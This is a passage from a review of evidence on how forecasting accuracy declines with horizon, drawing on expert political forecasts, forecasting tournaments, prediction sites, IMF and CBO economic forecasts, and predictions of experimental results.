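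Border experts had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation experts had more reliable knowledge, since the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that change borders. This is plausible, but two topics are too few to test it.

The difference from the original project is larger than any effect of horizon within it. A resolution of 0.046 means that the proliferation experts predicted about 59% of the variation in outcomes over the three horizons. On borders, experts predicted about 26% and non-experts 30%. Specialists in the original project predicted only 16% at one or two years. The comparison is rough, because the later study mixes horizons and its list of possible nuclear powers included unlikely ones such as Sweden. Still, it suggests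 that the subject of a forecast can affect accuracy more than an extra twenty years of horizon. Party control in a democracy can change at every election, whereas a country usually needs years to build a bomb and often leaves signs that it is doing so.

Combining several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. At 5 and 10 years, the best results usually came from a statistical method designed to pool forecasters' different information, but at 25 years a simple average was slightly better. The researchers think forecasters had distinct, useful knowledge at the shorter horizons, while their disagreements at 25 years were mostly random error, which averaging removes. If so, a developer who needs long-range judgements would gain more from asking several judges than from searching for one with special information.

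Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them beyond 25 years. The projected error on borders reached 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, just after 50 years. The proliferation experts' projected error was still well below 0.25 after a century. These projections rest on only three horizons, and always saying 50% is a weak strategy for rare events.

### Sceptics, meliorists and the choice of questions

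Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought about results like these. Radical sceptics think long-range political forecasting is futile because small accidents can send history in a different direction, so any apparent success is luck. Moderate meliorists think forecasters can do well on some subjects and for some periods, and that researchers can find out which.

Sceptics can point out that Tetlock and colleagues made the test easier by their choice of questions. They kept only subjects where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years, which excluded most of what people want to know about politics. In an online discussion of Muehlhauser's review, *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a former prediction-market trader made a similar objection to all measurements of this kind. The trader argued that everyone would look brilliant if asked whether the sun will exist in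 ten years, but nobody would if asked about a coin toss in ten years. How fast accuracy falls therefore depends on the list of questions. The researchers concede that their list was biased, and present the results only as proof that long-range skill is possible.

The proliferation experts still beat the generalists when the researchers excluded easy cases such as Brazil and Sweden, which any attentive newspaper reader could have dismissed. The narrowest version of this check used only the three countries that became nuclear powers, which is weak evidence because it favours anyone who gives high probabilities. A broader version that added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya is more convincing, since those countries did not become declared nuclear powers.

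The small number of events is a harder problem to solve. The statistical tests compare experts and non-experts on 126 combinations of country and horizon, but every correct prediction of proliferation concerns India, Pakistan or North Korea. If one of those governments had decided differently, the scores could have changed noticeably. To test how much this mattered, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and the experts' advantage grew slightly. When they added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

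In 1997, experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while non-experts put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. Had one occurred by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for non-experts. We can't tell from one outcome whether 5% was a good estimate or the experts were lucky.

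The answer scale made rare events even harder to assess. It had steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told forecasters to answer zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who thought a country had a 4% chance of building a bomb gave the same answer as someone who thought it was impossible. This rounding has little effect on Brier scores, but the difference between 4% and zero could be very important to someone planning for a disaster.

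Meliorists can also make excuses, such as blaming rushed conditions for the experts' poor results on borders, but the generalists did just as well under the same conditions. Tetlock and colleagues worry that each side can explain away almost any result, so they propose that both commit to predictions before the next study. In their example, sceptics might predict that experts' advantage over non-experts beyond five years will be zero standard deviations, give or take 0.1, while meliorists might predict 0.20, give or take 0.15.

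Neither prediction would have fitted both subjects well. Experts led by 0.40 on proliferation, far above the sceptics' figure, while non-experts led by 0.08 on borders. Such bets would also settle only whether experts beat generalists, not whether anyone can forecast at all. Both groups still beat the base rate on borders over the three horizons combined, even though expertise made no difference there.

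## Forecasting tournaments and public prediction sites

Tetlock's political experts mostly answered each question once, years before the outcome. In a forecasting tournament, people compete to give the most accurate probabilities and can usually revise them until the question closes, so researchers can see how accuracy on a single question changes as its outcome gets nearer. Public prediction websites keep similar records. Together these sources contain hundreds of thousands of scored forecasts, far more than the 25-year study of borders and nuclear weapons, but most of those forecasts look less than a year ahead. A curve of accuracy against horizon drawn from these records can also easily mislead, because accuracy can rise or fall with the horizon for reasons unrelated to foresight.

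### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which five research groups supplied daily probabilities for world events. Tetlock helped lead one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. After two years the project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of the project's forecasts, 494,552 in total, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions. The forecasters were well-educated volunteers, not specialists, and most spent several hours a week on the task.

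To keep the questions hard, IARPA rejected events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. It generally wanted questions that would resolve within a year. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average and 549 at most.

The forecasters were well calibrated. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they considered most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time, a gap of about 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for the experts in Tetlock's original project. An hour of training in probability roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the benefit lasted all year. Confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached, so forecasters seemed to know roughly how much less accurate their earlier forecasts were.

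Forecasts of complete certainty were an exception, coming true only 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. Near-certain forecasts were least reliable when people made them soon after a question opened. A developer should therefore be wary of a judge who is sure about a distant outcome, even if that judge is usually right when sure about a near one.

Moore and colleagues left out the superforecasters, whom the project had picked for their accuracy in earlier years. The best-known evidence on how superforecasters did at different horizons is a chart from an unpublished report to IARPA, which Muehlhauser reproduced in his review for Open Philanthropy. The chart covers questions with two possible answers and measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Perfect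 forecasts score 1, while random guesses or identical forecasts for every question score 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it is closer to resolution than to calibration.

About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters scored roughly 0.5. Superforecasters scored well above that, and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Just before closing, both groups almost always gave the correct outcome a probability above 50%.

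Ordinary forecasters' accuracy fell to chance after about one year, sooner than the five years popularly claimed. But forecasts by the experts in Tetlock's earlier research kept most of their predictive information at three to five years. The most likely reason for the difference is that IARPA had removed questions with fairly obvious answers.

The chart provides very little evidence about longer horizons. Muehlhauser thought it was at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" beyond a year, but it is also compatible with a steep fall in the second year. Most forecasts in the project had horizons of one to six months, so the results at 375 days come from the minority of questions that stayed open that long, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest. The gap between the two groups is more informative than the shape of either curve, because both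 groups were forecasting the same kinds of events at the same horizon. It suggests that some people can partly predict events a year ahead that most people can't.

The tournament also included 72 conditional questions. One asked whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test if a United Nations committee expanded its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee didn't. Forecasters gave a probability for each case, but the researchers could score only the probability for the case that occurred. Even accurate answers to such questions are not quite impact forecasts, since the committee might expand the list because it already expects a test.

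### Questions with a deadline

Many tournament questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Moore and colleagues noted that accuracy improved as forecasters gained information, "even if that information is simply the passage of time." On a question with a deadline, the passage of time can make scores much better even if forecasters get no better at predicting the near future.

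Suppose one of the city's old water mains has a 50% chance of bursting in any year, and the risk is the same every day. On 1 January, an engineer forecasts whether it will burst by the end of the year. If it is still intact after m months, the chance that it bursts before the deadline is

1 − 0.5^((12 − m)/12)

An engineer who knows the risk exactly would give these forecasts:

| Months without a burst | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
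|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 29% | 0.21 |
| 9 | 16% | 0.13 |
| 11 | 6% | 0.05 |

The engineer's error is almost five times as large a year ahead as a month ahead because the question covers twelve months of risk instead of one. In January, the engineer already knew that an intact main has a 6% chance of bursting in any given month, including December, and has since learned only that it hasn't burst yet.

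A fair benchmark has to account for the time left too. Anyone who applied the yearly rate to the remaining months would score the same as the engineer, so the engineer has no skill at any point in the year. Researchers could also avoid the problem by asking about periods of equal length at different distances into the future, such as whether a main will burst this December and whether one will burst in December five years from now.

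Measuring the horizon back from the day a question closed can create another illusion. Suppose one of two identical mains bursts at the end of June, closing its question early, and the other survives the year. One month before closing, the engineer gave the first main a 33% chance of bursting, because seven months of the year remained, and the second a 6% chance, because only one month remained. The engineer seems to have known which main would burst, but the forecasts differed only because they were made at different times of year. The Good Judgment Project chart also counts back from closing, so some of the improvement it shows near the end may have this cause. This is unlikely to explain why superforecasters outperformed others at 375 days, since both groups faced the same deadlines.

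People judge plans before the period of risk begins. If a judge earned a good record mainly from forecasts made in the last weeks before deadlines, that record is weak evidence of how well they would score a newly proposed ten-year plan.

### Comparing different questions

Two websites hold most of the public data on forecasts made more than a year ahead. On PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, anyone can post a question or decide how it turned out. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, has moderators and written rules for settling each question. It also runs tournaments for AI systems. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the best systems nearly matched Metaculus's professional forecasters that summer.

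On PredictionBook, long-range forecasts scored better than short-range ones. The table covers 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 people. The last column gives the score the same forecasts would have received if perfectly calibrated. This score is lower when people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
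| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Scores probably improved at longer horizons because people asked different questions about the distant future, not because they could predict events five years away better than events five months away. Between the shortest and longest horizons, the actual score fell by 0.022 and the score expected under perfect calibration fell by 0.020. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from questions on which people felt able to give more extreme answers. Experience doesn't explain the pattern, because the mix of frequent and occasional users was similar at every horizon.

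This would be Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data. In the invented figures below, forecasts of both elections and population become less accurate at longer horizons. But most of the short-range questions are about elections, which are hard to forecast, and most of the long-range ones are about population, which is easier.

| Subject | Brier score under 1 year | Brier score over 5 years |
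|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.20 (80% of forecasts) | 0.24 (20% of forecasts) |
| Population | 0.05 (20% of forecasts) | 0.10 (80% of forecasts) |
| All forecasts | 0.17 | 0.13 |

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, tests this explanation by comparing forecasts in three ways, using about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 data points from Metaculus. When niplav pooled all the forecasts, error rose very slightly with the horizon on Metaculus (correlation 0.02) and fell slightly on PredictionBook (−0.02). When niplav compared whole questions, those that took longer to resolve had slightly better forecasts on PredictionBook, but there was no clear relationship on Metaculus.

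The third method compares early and late forecasts on the same question, which keeps the subject constant. On both sites, earlier forecasts were less accurate on average. For each extra day before the outcome, the Brier score rose by an average of about 0.0025 on PredictionBook, among questions with at least ten forecasts, and 0.003 on Metaculus. niplav later obtained 228,872 individual Metaculus forecasts and found a similar result, with an average correlation of 0.19 between horizon and error within a question.

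These slopes are too steep to use for long horizons. As niplav points out, extending them beyond about a year would give Brier scores above 1, which is impossible. Deadlines probably account for part of the steepness, because an event has less time to happen as its deadline approaches. Comparing forecasts within a question removes differences in subject but leaves this effect in full. Pooling forecasts across questions can therefore understate how much accuracy falls with horizon, while comparing them within a question can overstate it.

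Estimates of when forecasts become no better than chance also vary widely. Niplav fitted one type of curve to the pooled forecasts and estimated that the Brier score would reach 0.24, close to the 0.25 for always saying 50%, after 3.6 years on Metaculus and 18 years on PredictionBook. Another type of curve gave 75 days and less than one day. On the larger Metaculus dataset, the two types gave 638 and 111 days. Both level off at 0.25 by design, so they can be used to estimate when accuracy falls to chance, but not whether it does. Niplav warns readers not to put much trust in the numbers.

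Scores differed more between people than between any of these horizons. PredictionBook users who made only one forecast had an average Brier score of 0.245, barely better than always saying 50%, while those who made more than 100 averaged 0.153. Both groups forecast about eleven months ahead on average. This doesn't prove that practice helps, because people who forecast badly may give up sooner.

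### Expecting too much to happen

The PredictionBook data also show a bias that grew with the time horizon. Most questions were about whether some event would happen, and events happened less often than forecasters expected, particularly at horizons of more than a year. A separate straight-line correction for each horizon gives a rough idea of the size of the bias among regular users. It lowers a 60% forecast to about 55% at less than one year, 44% at one to three years, 45% at three to five years and 41% beyond five.

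These corrections are only approximate. They came from half of the data, and when applied to the other half, they worked well only for horizons under a year. But Metaculus forecasts showed a similar pattern, with good calibration for horizons under a year and too many predicted events at longer horizons.

One plausible cause is that people neglect base rates. When a question describes a specific and believable event, forecasters may be reluctant to give it less than a 10% chance, especially if it has years to happen. On PredictionBook, even the low long-range forecasts tended to be too high. Overconfidence in the usual sense can't fully explain this, because it would make high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low.

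If judges of plans have the same habit, they will overrate plans that depend on particular events several years away, such as the opening of a desalination plant in year eight. When every plan has the same timetable, the habit may inflate all the scores without changing their order. It will do more harm when a judge compares a plan with benefits expected next year to one with benefits expected in ten years.

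### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a more recent tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, so the results cover horizons of up to about three years.

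Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

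The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants did not beat two simple rules. One rule assumed that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

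Participants expected too much progress in climate technology by 2024. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

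They made the opposite mistake on AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the results AI systems went on to achieve. The first three results are on standard tests of competition mathematics, knowledge of academic and professional subjects, and comprehension of long texts. The last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

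| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results are not independent tests, because they all depended on how quickly large language models improved. One wrong belief about that would have spoiled every answer. But other records also show forecasters underestimating AI progress. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that progress on the MATH benchmark was so fast that forecasters had considered it very unlikely. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and continued to do so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated.

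The pattern has continued since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. They may have had better information, but they also had commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and people with such incentives will look accurate whenever progress happens to be rapid.

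Superforecasters may have done badly here because of their habit of predicting little change. In geopolitics that is often the safest forecast, as the no-change rule's good results in the 2022 tournament show. In a field where performance is climbing quickly, the same caution produces large errors within two or three years. A judge chosen for accuracy on political questions could therefore be a poor choice for a plan that depends on new technology. Expecting faster change wouldn't reliably fix the problem, as the hydrogen forecasts show.

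The organisers had also hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to decide whose views about the rest of the century deserved more trust. They found no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The most accurate participants agreed no more than the rest did about whether the risks are high or low. Nobody yet knows which estimates are right, so the result doesn't show that short-range accuracy is useless for choosing long-range forecasters. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute will be able to check whether the people who forecast well over three years also did so over eight.

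## The record of macroeconomic forecasts

Tournament results are hard to interpret because the questions differ from one horizon to the next. But economists have forecast the same few quantities on fixed dates for decades. Every spring and autumn, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth in almost all of its 190 member countries, for the current year and each of the next five. Researchers can therefore compare how accurately economists predicted the same year's growth five years, one year and a few months ahead. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) also checks its own record regularly, and CBO (2025) compared its forecasts since 1976 with those of the Administration and private economists.

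Macroeconomic forecasts also have an obvious benchmark, the historical average. As with the base rate, an economist can fail to beat it and still do much better than chance.

### How far ahead growth forecasts beat the average

Breitung and Knüppel used simulations to show how estimation errors shorten the useful range of a forecast. They also designed tests to find how far ahead real forecasts remain informative. The main test compares the average squared error of all forecasts made at a given horizon with the variance of the outcomes, which is the average squared error from predicting the period's average every time.

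Suppose quarterly growth has a variance of 0.36, which is also the benchmark's average squared error. If forecasts made one quarter ahead have an average squared error of 0.27, their error is 25% lower than the benchmark's. If forecasts made three quarters ahead have an average squared error of 0.35, their small advantage could easily be luck. The researchers check each horizon in turn, starting with the shortest, until they can no longer distinguish the advantage from luck. The last horizon before that point is the informative horizon.

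They also tested whether the forecasts correlate with the outcomes. A forecaster who always predicts half a point too high can pass this test, so it is closer to a test of resolution.

Breitung and Knüppel applied both tests to surveys by Consensus Economics, a company that collects forecasts from banks and research institutes. They used the average forecast, up to six quarters ahead, for each of seven large economies and the euro area between 1996 and 2016. The table gives the median result across these economies.

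| Quantity | Informative horizon, error test | Informative horizon, correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.5 quarters | 2 quarters |
| Growth in household consumption | 0.5 quarters | 3 quarters |
| Change in short-term interest rates | 2 quarters | 2 quarters |
| Inflation over the previous year | 3 quarters | 3 quarters |

Inflation seems to be the easiest to forecast mostly because of how economists measure it. The annual rate compares prices with those of a year earlier, so when a forecast looks less than a year ahead, part of the period it covers has already passed. Combining the known price changes with the historical average for the remaining months would beat the historical average alone at horizons of up to about three quarters. Professional forecasters hardly did better than this method. Their longer-range forecasts for US inflation in 2016 settled at about 2.3%, almost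 exactly the average for the period.

Japan was an exception. Breitung and Knüppel had left out periods affected by large changes in sales tax there. When they included those periods, inflation forecasts were informative at all six quarters, because the government had announced the changes well in advance and forecasters already knew about a decision that would affect inflation.

These tests can miss weak skill. In simulations of a series that was very slightly predictable two periods ahead, they identified the correct horizon only about 10–35% of the time and usually stopped at one period. If the tests find skill only up to two quarters ahead in twenty years of data, a little undetected skill may therefore remain beyond that point. In the later journal version, Breitung and Knüppel also compared forecasts with the average known at the time, and still found the forecasts "barely informative"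 beyond two to four quarters.

### Growth compared with slower-moving quantities

Professional forecasters might have overlooked patterns that a statistical model would find. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, looked for such patterns in US and Canadian data from 1969 to 2004, using models with up to 229 economic series. They measured a model's skill as the percentage by which its squared error was lower than that of using the average as the forecast.

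The best models achieved a reduction of at least 5% only one quarter ahead for GDP growth in both countries, and only one month ahead for US industrial production. They still achieved it three years ahead for inflation and four years ahead for the trade balance, the longest horizons tested. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* (Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith, 2003) found that models using many data series made short-range forecasts of output and investment growth more accurate, but found no evidence that they extended the maximum horizon.

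The long horizon for inflation may be exaggerated. Inflation was high in the 1970s and much lower by the 1990s, so a forecast equal to recent inflation would easily beat one equal to the average of the whole period. Galbraith and Tkacz warn that a shift of this kind can exaggerate the informative horizon. The shift probably also explains much of the difference from the Consensus Economics results, which begin in 1996, when inflation in most large economies was fairly stable. When inflation is stable, forecasters have little chance to show skill, because the average is already a good forecast, but their errors are also smaller. CBO (2013) reported that its five-year forecasts since the early 1980s had missed by 0.6 percentage points a year for inflation and 1.2 for growth.

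Economists often forecast well beyond these horizons. Galbraith and Tkacz checked about eighty published studies and found that those of US GDP typically included forecasts up to eight quarters ahead, with one extending to forty. This is harmless if the forecasters know that their best long-range forecast is close to the average. For example, CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives specific reasons for faster growth in 2026, such as recent legislation and a rebound after a lapse in government funding. For 2027 to 2036, it projects average growth of 1.8% a year. A council could reasonably use such a figure to estimate its tax revenue, but not to choose a good year to start building.

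### The IMF's five-year forecasts

The IMF's records extend the comparison to forecasts five years ahead and to many poorer countries. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined forecasts of growth in 2004–17. For a typical advanced economy, forecasts made in the autumn for the current year missed by about 0.7 percentage points. Forecasts made in the spring for the following year missed by about 1.8 points, and forecasts up to five years ahead missed by a similar amount.

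Growth tends to return to its average, so forecast errors stop increasing once they are about as large as the normal variation in growth. By the second year, the forecasters' information had already lost most of its predictive value. Similar errors at two and five years therefore don't show that the two horizons are equally hard to forecast.

The IMF's growth forecasts lose much of their advantage over a simple average of past growth as the horizon lengthens. Celasun and colleagues compared the squared error of the IMF's forecasts with that of each country's average past growth, calculated only from figures available when the IMF made the forecast. For the current year, the IMF's squared error was less than about 60% of the past average's in three-quarters of countries. At three to five years, the past average was more accurate than the IMF in close to half of countries. In about half of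 advanced economies, the IMF had already lost its advantage by the spring forecast for the following year.

The IMF's errors were largest for countries that export oil and gas, at about 3.7 percentage points three to five years ahead. Yet its forecasts for these countries were among its best when compared with a forecast of average past growth, because their growth varies so much that the average is a poor guide. A developer who looked only at raw error would wrongly conclude that the IMF was worst at forecasting these countries.

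The IMF's forecasts were also more optimistic at longer horizons. They showed little bias for the current and following year, but in the median country they were about 0.3 percentage points too high at two years and 0.5 at three to five. In a quarter of countries, the long-range forecasts were more than one point too high. If forecasts typically miss by 1.8 points, a constant bias of 0.5 accounts for only about 8% of the squared error (0.25 out of 3.24). Correcting the bias could be enough to put a forecaster back ahead of the average, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

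These results make the IMF's forecasts look more accurate than its full record would. Celasun and colleagues left out 2009, when the global financial crisis caused growth to collapse, along with years of major natural disasters and cross-border wars, because nobody could reasonably have predicted these events. That makes sense for judging the forecasters, but a city that relies on a forecast is also affected by its errors in those years.

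The number of countries also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because forecast errors are correlated across countries. When the IMF overestimated China's growth five years ahead, it tended to overestimate growth elsewhere too, and the link was statistically significant in nearly 40% of economies. Similarly, someone judging AI plans who is wrong about a factor that affects many of them could misjudge those plans in the same direction.

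### Optimism about the next decade

Few growth forecasts look more than five years ahead. Ho and Mauro (2015), in *Prognosis*, studied forecasts that the IMF and World Bank made between 2006 and 2013 for about 70 developing economies. Most of the ten-year outcomes were not yet known, so they compared the forecasts with what past experience would suggest. Growth in one decade correlates only weakly with growth in the next (between zero and 0.5), and countries that grow unusually fast tend to slow down.

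For a country whose income per person had grown by 2.4% a year over the previous decade, the average for the sample, the typical official forecast for the next decade was 3.1% a year, whereas the historical pattern implied 2.0%. The gap was larger for countries that had recently grown fast, and larger still in forecasts for twenty years ahead. Ho and Mauro found similar optimism about large emerging economies in forecasts by private economists and by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which used quite different methods. The gap does not prove that the forecasts were wrong, because the forecasters might have known of reforms that justified faster growth. But when Ho and Mauro checked forecasts from 1990 to 2007 against actual growth up to five years later, the forecasts were too high on average, and more so at longer horizons.

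One reason is that forecasters find it awkward to predict a slowdown when they cannot name its cause. Ho and Mauro suggest asking why a country should keep growing faster than average, rather than why it should slow down. The same question would help a judge score a plan that depends on a boom continuing.

Small errors in growth forecasts can add up to large errors in expected debt. In Ho and Mauro's example, a government expects its debt to stay at 50% of GDP. If growth is one percentage point a year lower than expected and the government does not adjust its budget, debt exceeds 70% of GDP after ten years and 120% after twenty. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that countries with overly optimistic IMF forecasts were later more likely to have recessions and fiscal problems. They used a statistical method intended to separate the effect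 of optimism from other causes. If they are right, an overly optimistic forecast can make the outcome worse by changing what people do.

Long-range budget forecasts show a more mixed pattern. According to CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*, the agency has overestimated federal revenue by an average of 1.2% for the coming budget year and 5.6% for the sixth year. But a separate CBO evaluation of projections made since 1984 found that the agency's deficit and debt forecasts also tended to be too high, a pessimistic error, and were also less accurate at longer range.

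New policies can make even a short-range budget forecast less accurate. CBO (2026) found that its projections of revenue for fiscal year 2025 were 6% too low in June 2024 and 4% too low in January 2025. Without customs duties, which rose after the government increased tariffs, the errors would have been 4% and 2%. CBO's average error for the budget year is 6%, so both projections were still at least as accurate as usual.

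### Missed recessions

Economists are particularly bad at predicting downturns. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), An, Jalles and Loungani examined forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, counting any year in which output fell as a recession. They found 153 recessions, about 12% of the country-years studied. In April of the year before, the average private forecast was for output to fall in only five of the 153 cases, and the IMF predicted six. By October of the recession year, the average private forecast was for output to fall in 118.

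There were few false alarms. In April of the year before, private forecasters predicted 13 recessions, of which five happened and eight did not. The 38% success rate was about three times the base rate, but 13 predictions are too few to be sure that this was skill.

This record looks worse than it is, because a single growth figure can't show the chance of a recession. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 12% chance that output will shrink by 3% and an 88% chance that it will grow by 4%. The average is growth of about 3.2%, so the economist will forecast growth even while taking the risk of recession seriously. Someone who knew only that recessions happen 12% of the time would never predict one, and would be right 88% of the time.

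Forecasters had some early information, since their forecasts for recession years began to fall below their usual level around the middle of the year before. But they lowered them in small steps, whereas an efficient forecaster would have made most of the change as soon as the news arrived. They were also slow to recognise booms. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points below actual growth. An and colleagues think this points more to a lack of information, or to models that can't produce large swings, than to a reluctance to announce bad news.

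A judge with the same habits would score plans reasonably well in normal years but fail to identify which ones would survive a slump. Asking for the probability of a slump would at least show whether the judge had considered it.

### Honest ranges over 10 to 25 years

Growth forecasts lose their skill quickly, but Lunsford and West (2026) found some simple models that were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. Their paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six models on ten economic variables.

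The models produced ranges that were supposed to contain the outcome 68% of the time. In the more detailed working-paper version, Lunsford and West (2024) used about 150 years of data from up to 18 countries. They fitted each model to an initial 48 years, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, then moved forward one year and repeated the process.

The table compares three kinds of model. The first uses the historical average and assumes that each year is independent of the last. The second is also centred on the average but has a wider range, to allow for long periods above or below it. The third is the simple model that was best suited to each group of variables. It assumes a gradual return to the average for growth, inflation and similar quantities, and no change for interest rates, exchange rates and investment as a share of GDP. The score penalises both wide ranges and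 outcomes outside them. It is relative to the first model's score, and lower is better.

| Variables and model | Inside the range, 10 years | Inside the range, 25 years | Score, 10 years | Score, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and similar: average | 50% | 42% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Growth and similar: average, wider range | 64% | 58% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Growth and similar: gradual return | 70% | 66% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
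| Interest rates and similar: average | 13% | 9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Interest rates and similar: average, wider range | 35% | 22% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Interest rates and similar: no change | 70% | 72% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

These figures are medians across many countries and variables, and individual results varied. In the middle half of cases for interest rates and similar variables, the no-change model's 25-year ranges contained 39% to 84% of outcomes. No model was well calibrated at 50 years. The 150 years of data also provide less evidence than they seem to, because each country has at most four 25-year periods that don't overlap.

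For growth and similar variables, the gradual-return model was much better calibrated than the plain average because its ranges were typically 40–50% wider, but its score was almost the same. It was not noticeably better at predicting which countries or decades would do well. This is consistent with the short informative horizons for growth, since a forecaster can know how much growth usually varies without knowing whether the next decade will be a good one.

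CBO (2023) used the errors in its past forecasts to estimate a two-thirds chance that US growth would average between 0.6% and 3.1% a year over the next five years. At the bottom of that range the economy would be 3% larger after five years, and at the top 16% larger. Someone planning public spending should take the range seriously, but it covers both a very weak period and a strong one. CBO also found that its two-year forecasts were not, on the whole, more accurate than its five-year ones, probably because the forecasts are of average growth over the whole period, and good and bad years partly cancel out over five years.

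Better information narrows a well-calibrated range slowly. If outcomes follow a bell curve and a forecast captures a share s of their variance, the range is √(1 − s) times as wide as one based on the average alone. A forecaster who captures 16% of the variance can make the range only 8% narrower. Capturing half makes it 29% narrower, and halving the width requires capturing 75%. A forecaster with modest skill therefore still needs to give wide ranges, and one who gives narrow ranges for growth ten years ahead is probably overconfident.

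The ten-year results are more encouraging for interest rates and similar variables. The no-change model scored far lower than the average with a wider range, so its advantage did not come only from being more cautious. Today's interest rate seems to contain useful information about the average rate over the next decade. At 25 years, the two scores were nearly equal, so little of that information remained.

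## Experiments on predicting what an intervention will do

Growth forecasts are state forecasts, but judging a plan requires impact forecasts, which predict what an intervention will do. Researchers test impact forecasts by asking people to predict the results of randomised trials before publication. Few trials follow participants for more than five years, so most of the evidence is about effects that appear fairly quickly.

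### Forecasts that are informative but too high

*Forecasting Social Science*, by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt, found that average forecasts were informative but too high. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the field of the study did not help, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. People who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, so a developer choosing a judge will find track record more useful than field or confidence.

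Averaging several people's forecasts can help more than choosing a good forecaster. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts predicted how hard people would work at a task under 15 treatments, some of which offered money. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. It had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, so it accounted for about 59% of the variation among treatments.

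*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion. It compared predictions that 640 professional behavioural scientists made in five studies with simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". The scientists were consistently no better than these rules and often worse, partly because they overestimated how well interventions work.

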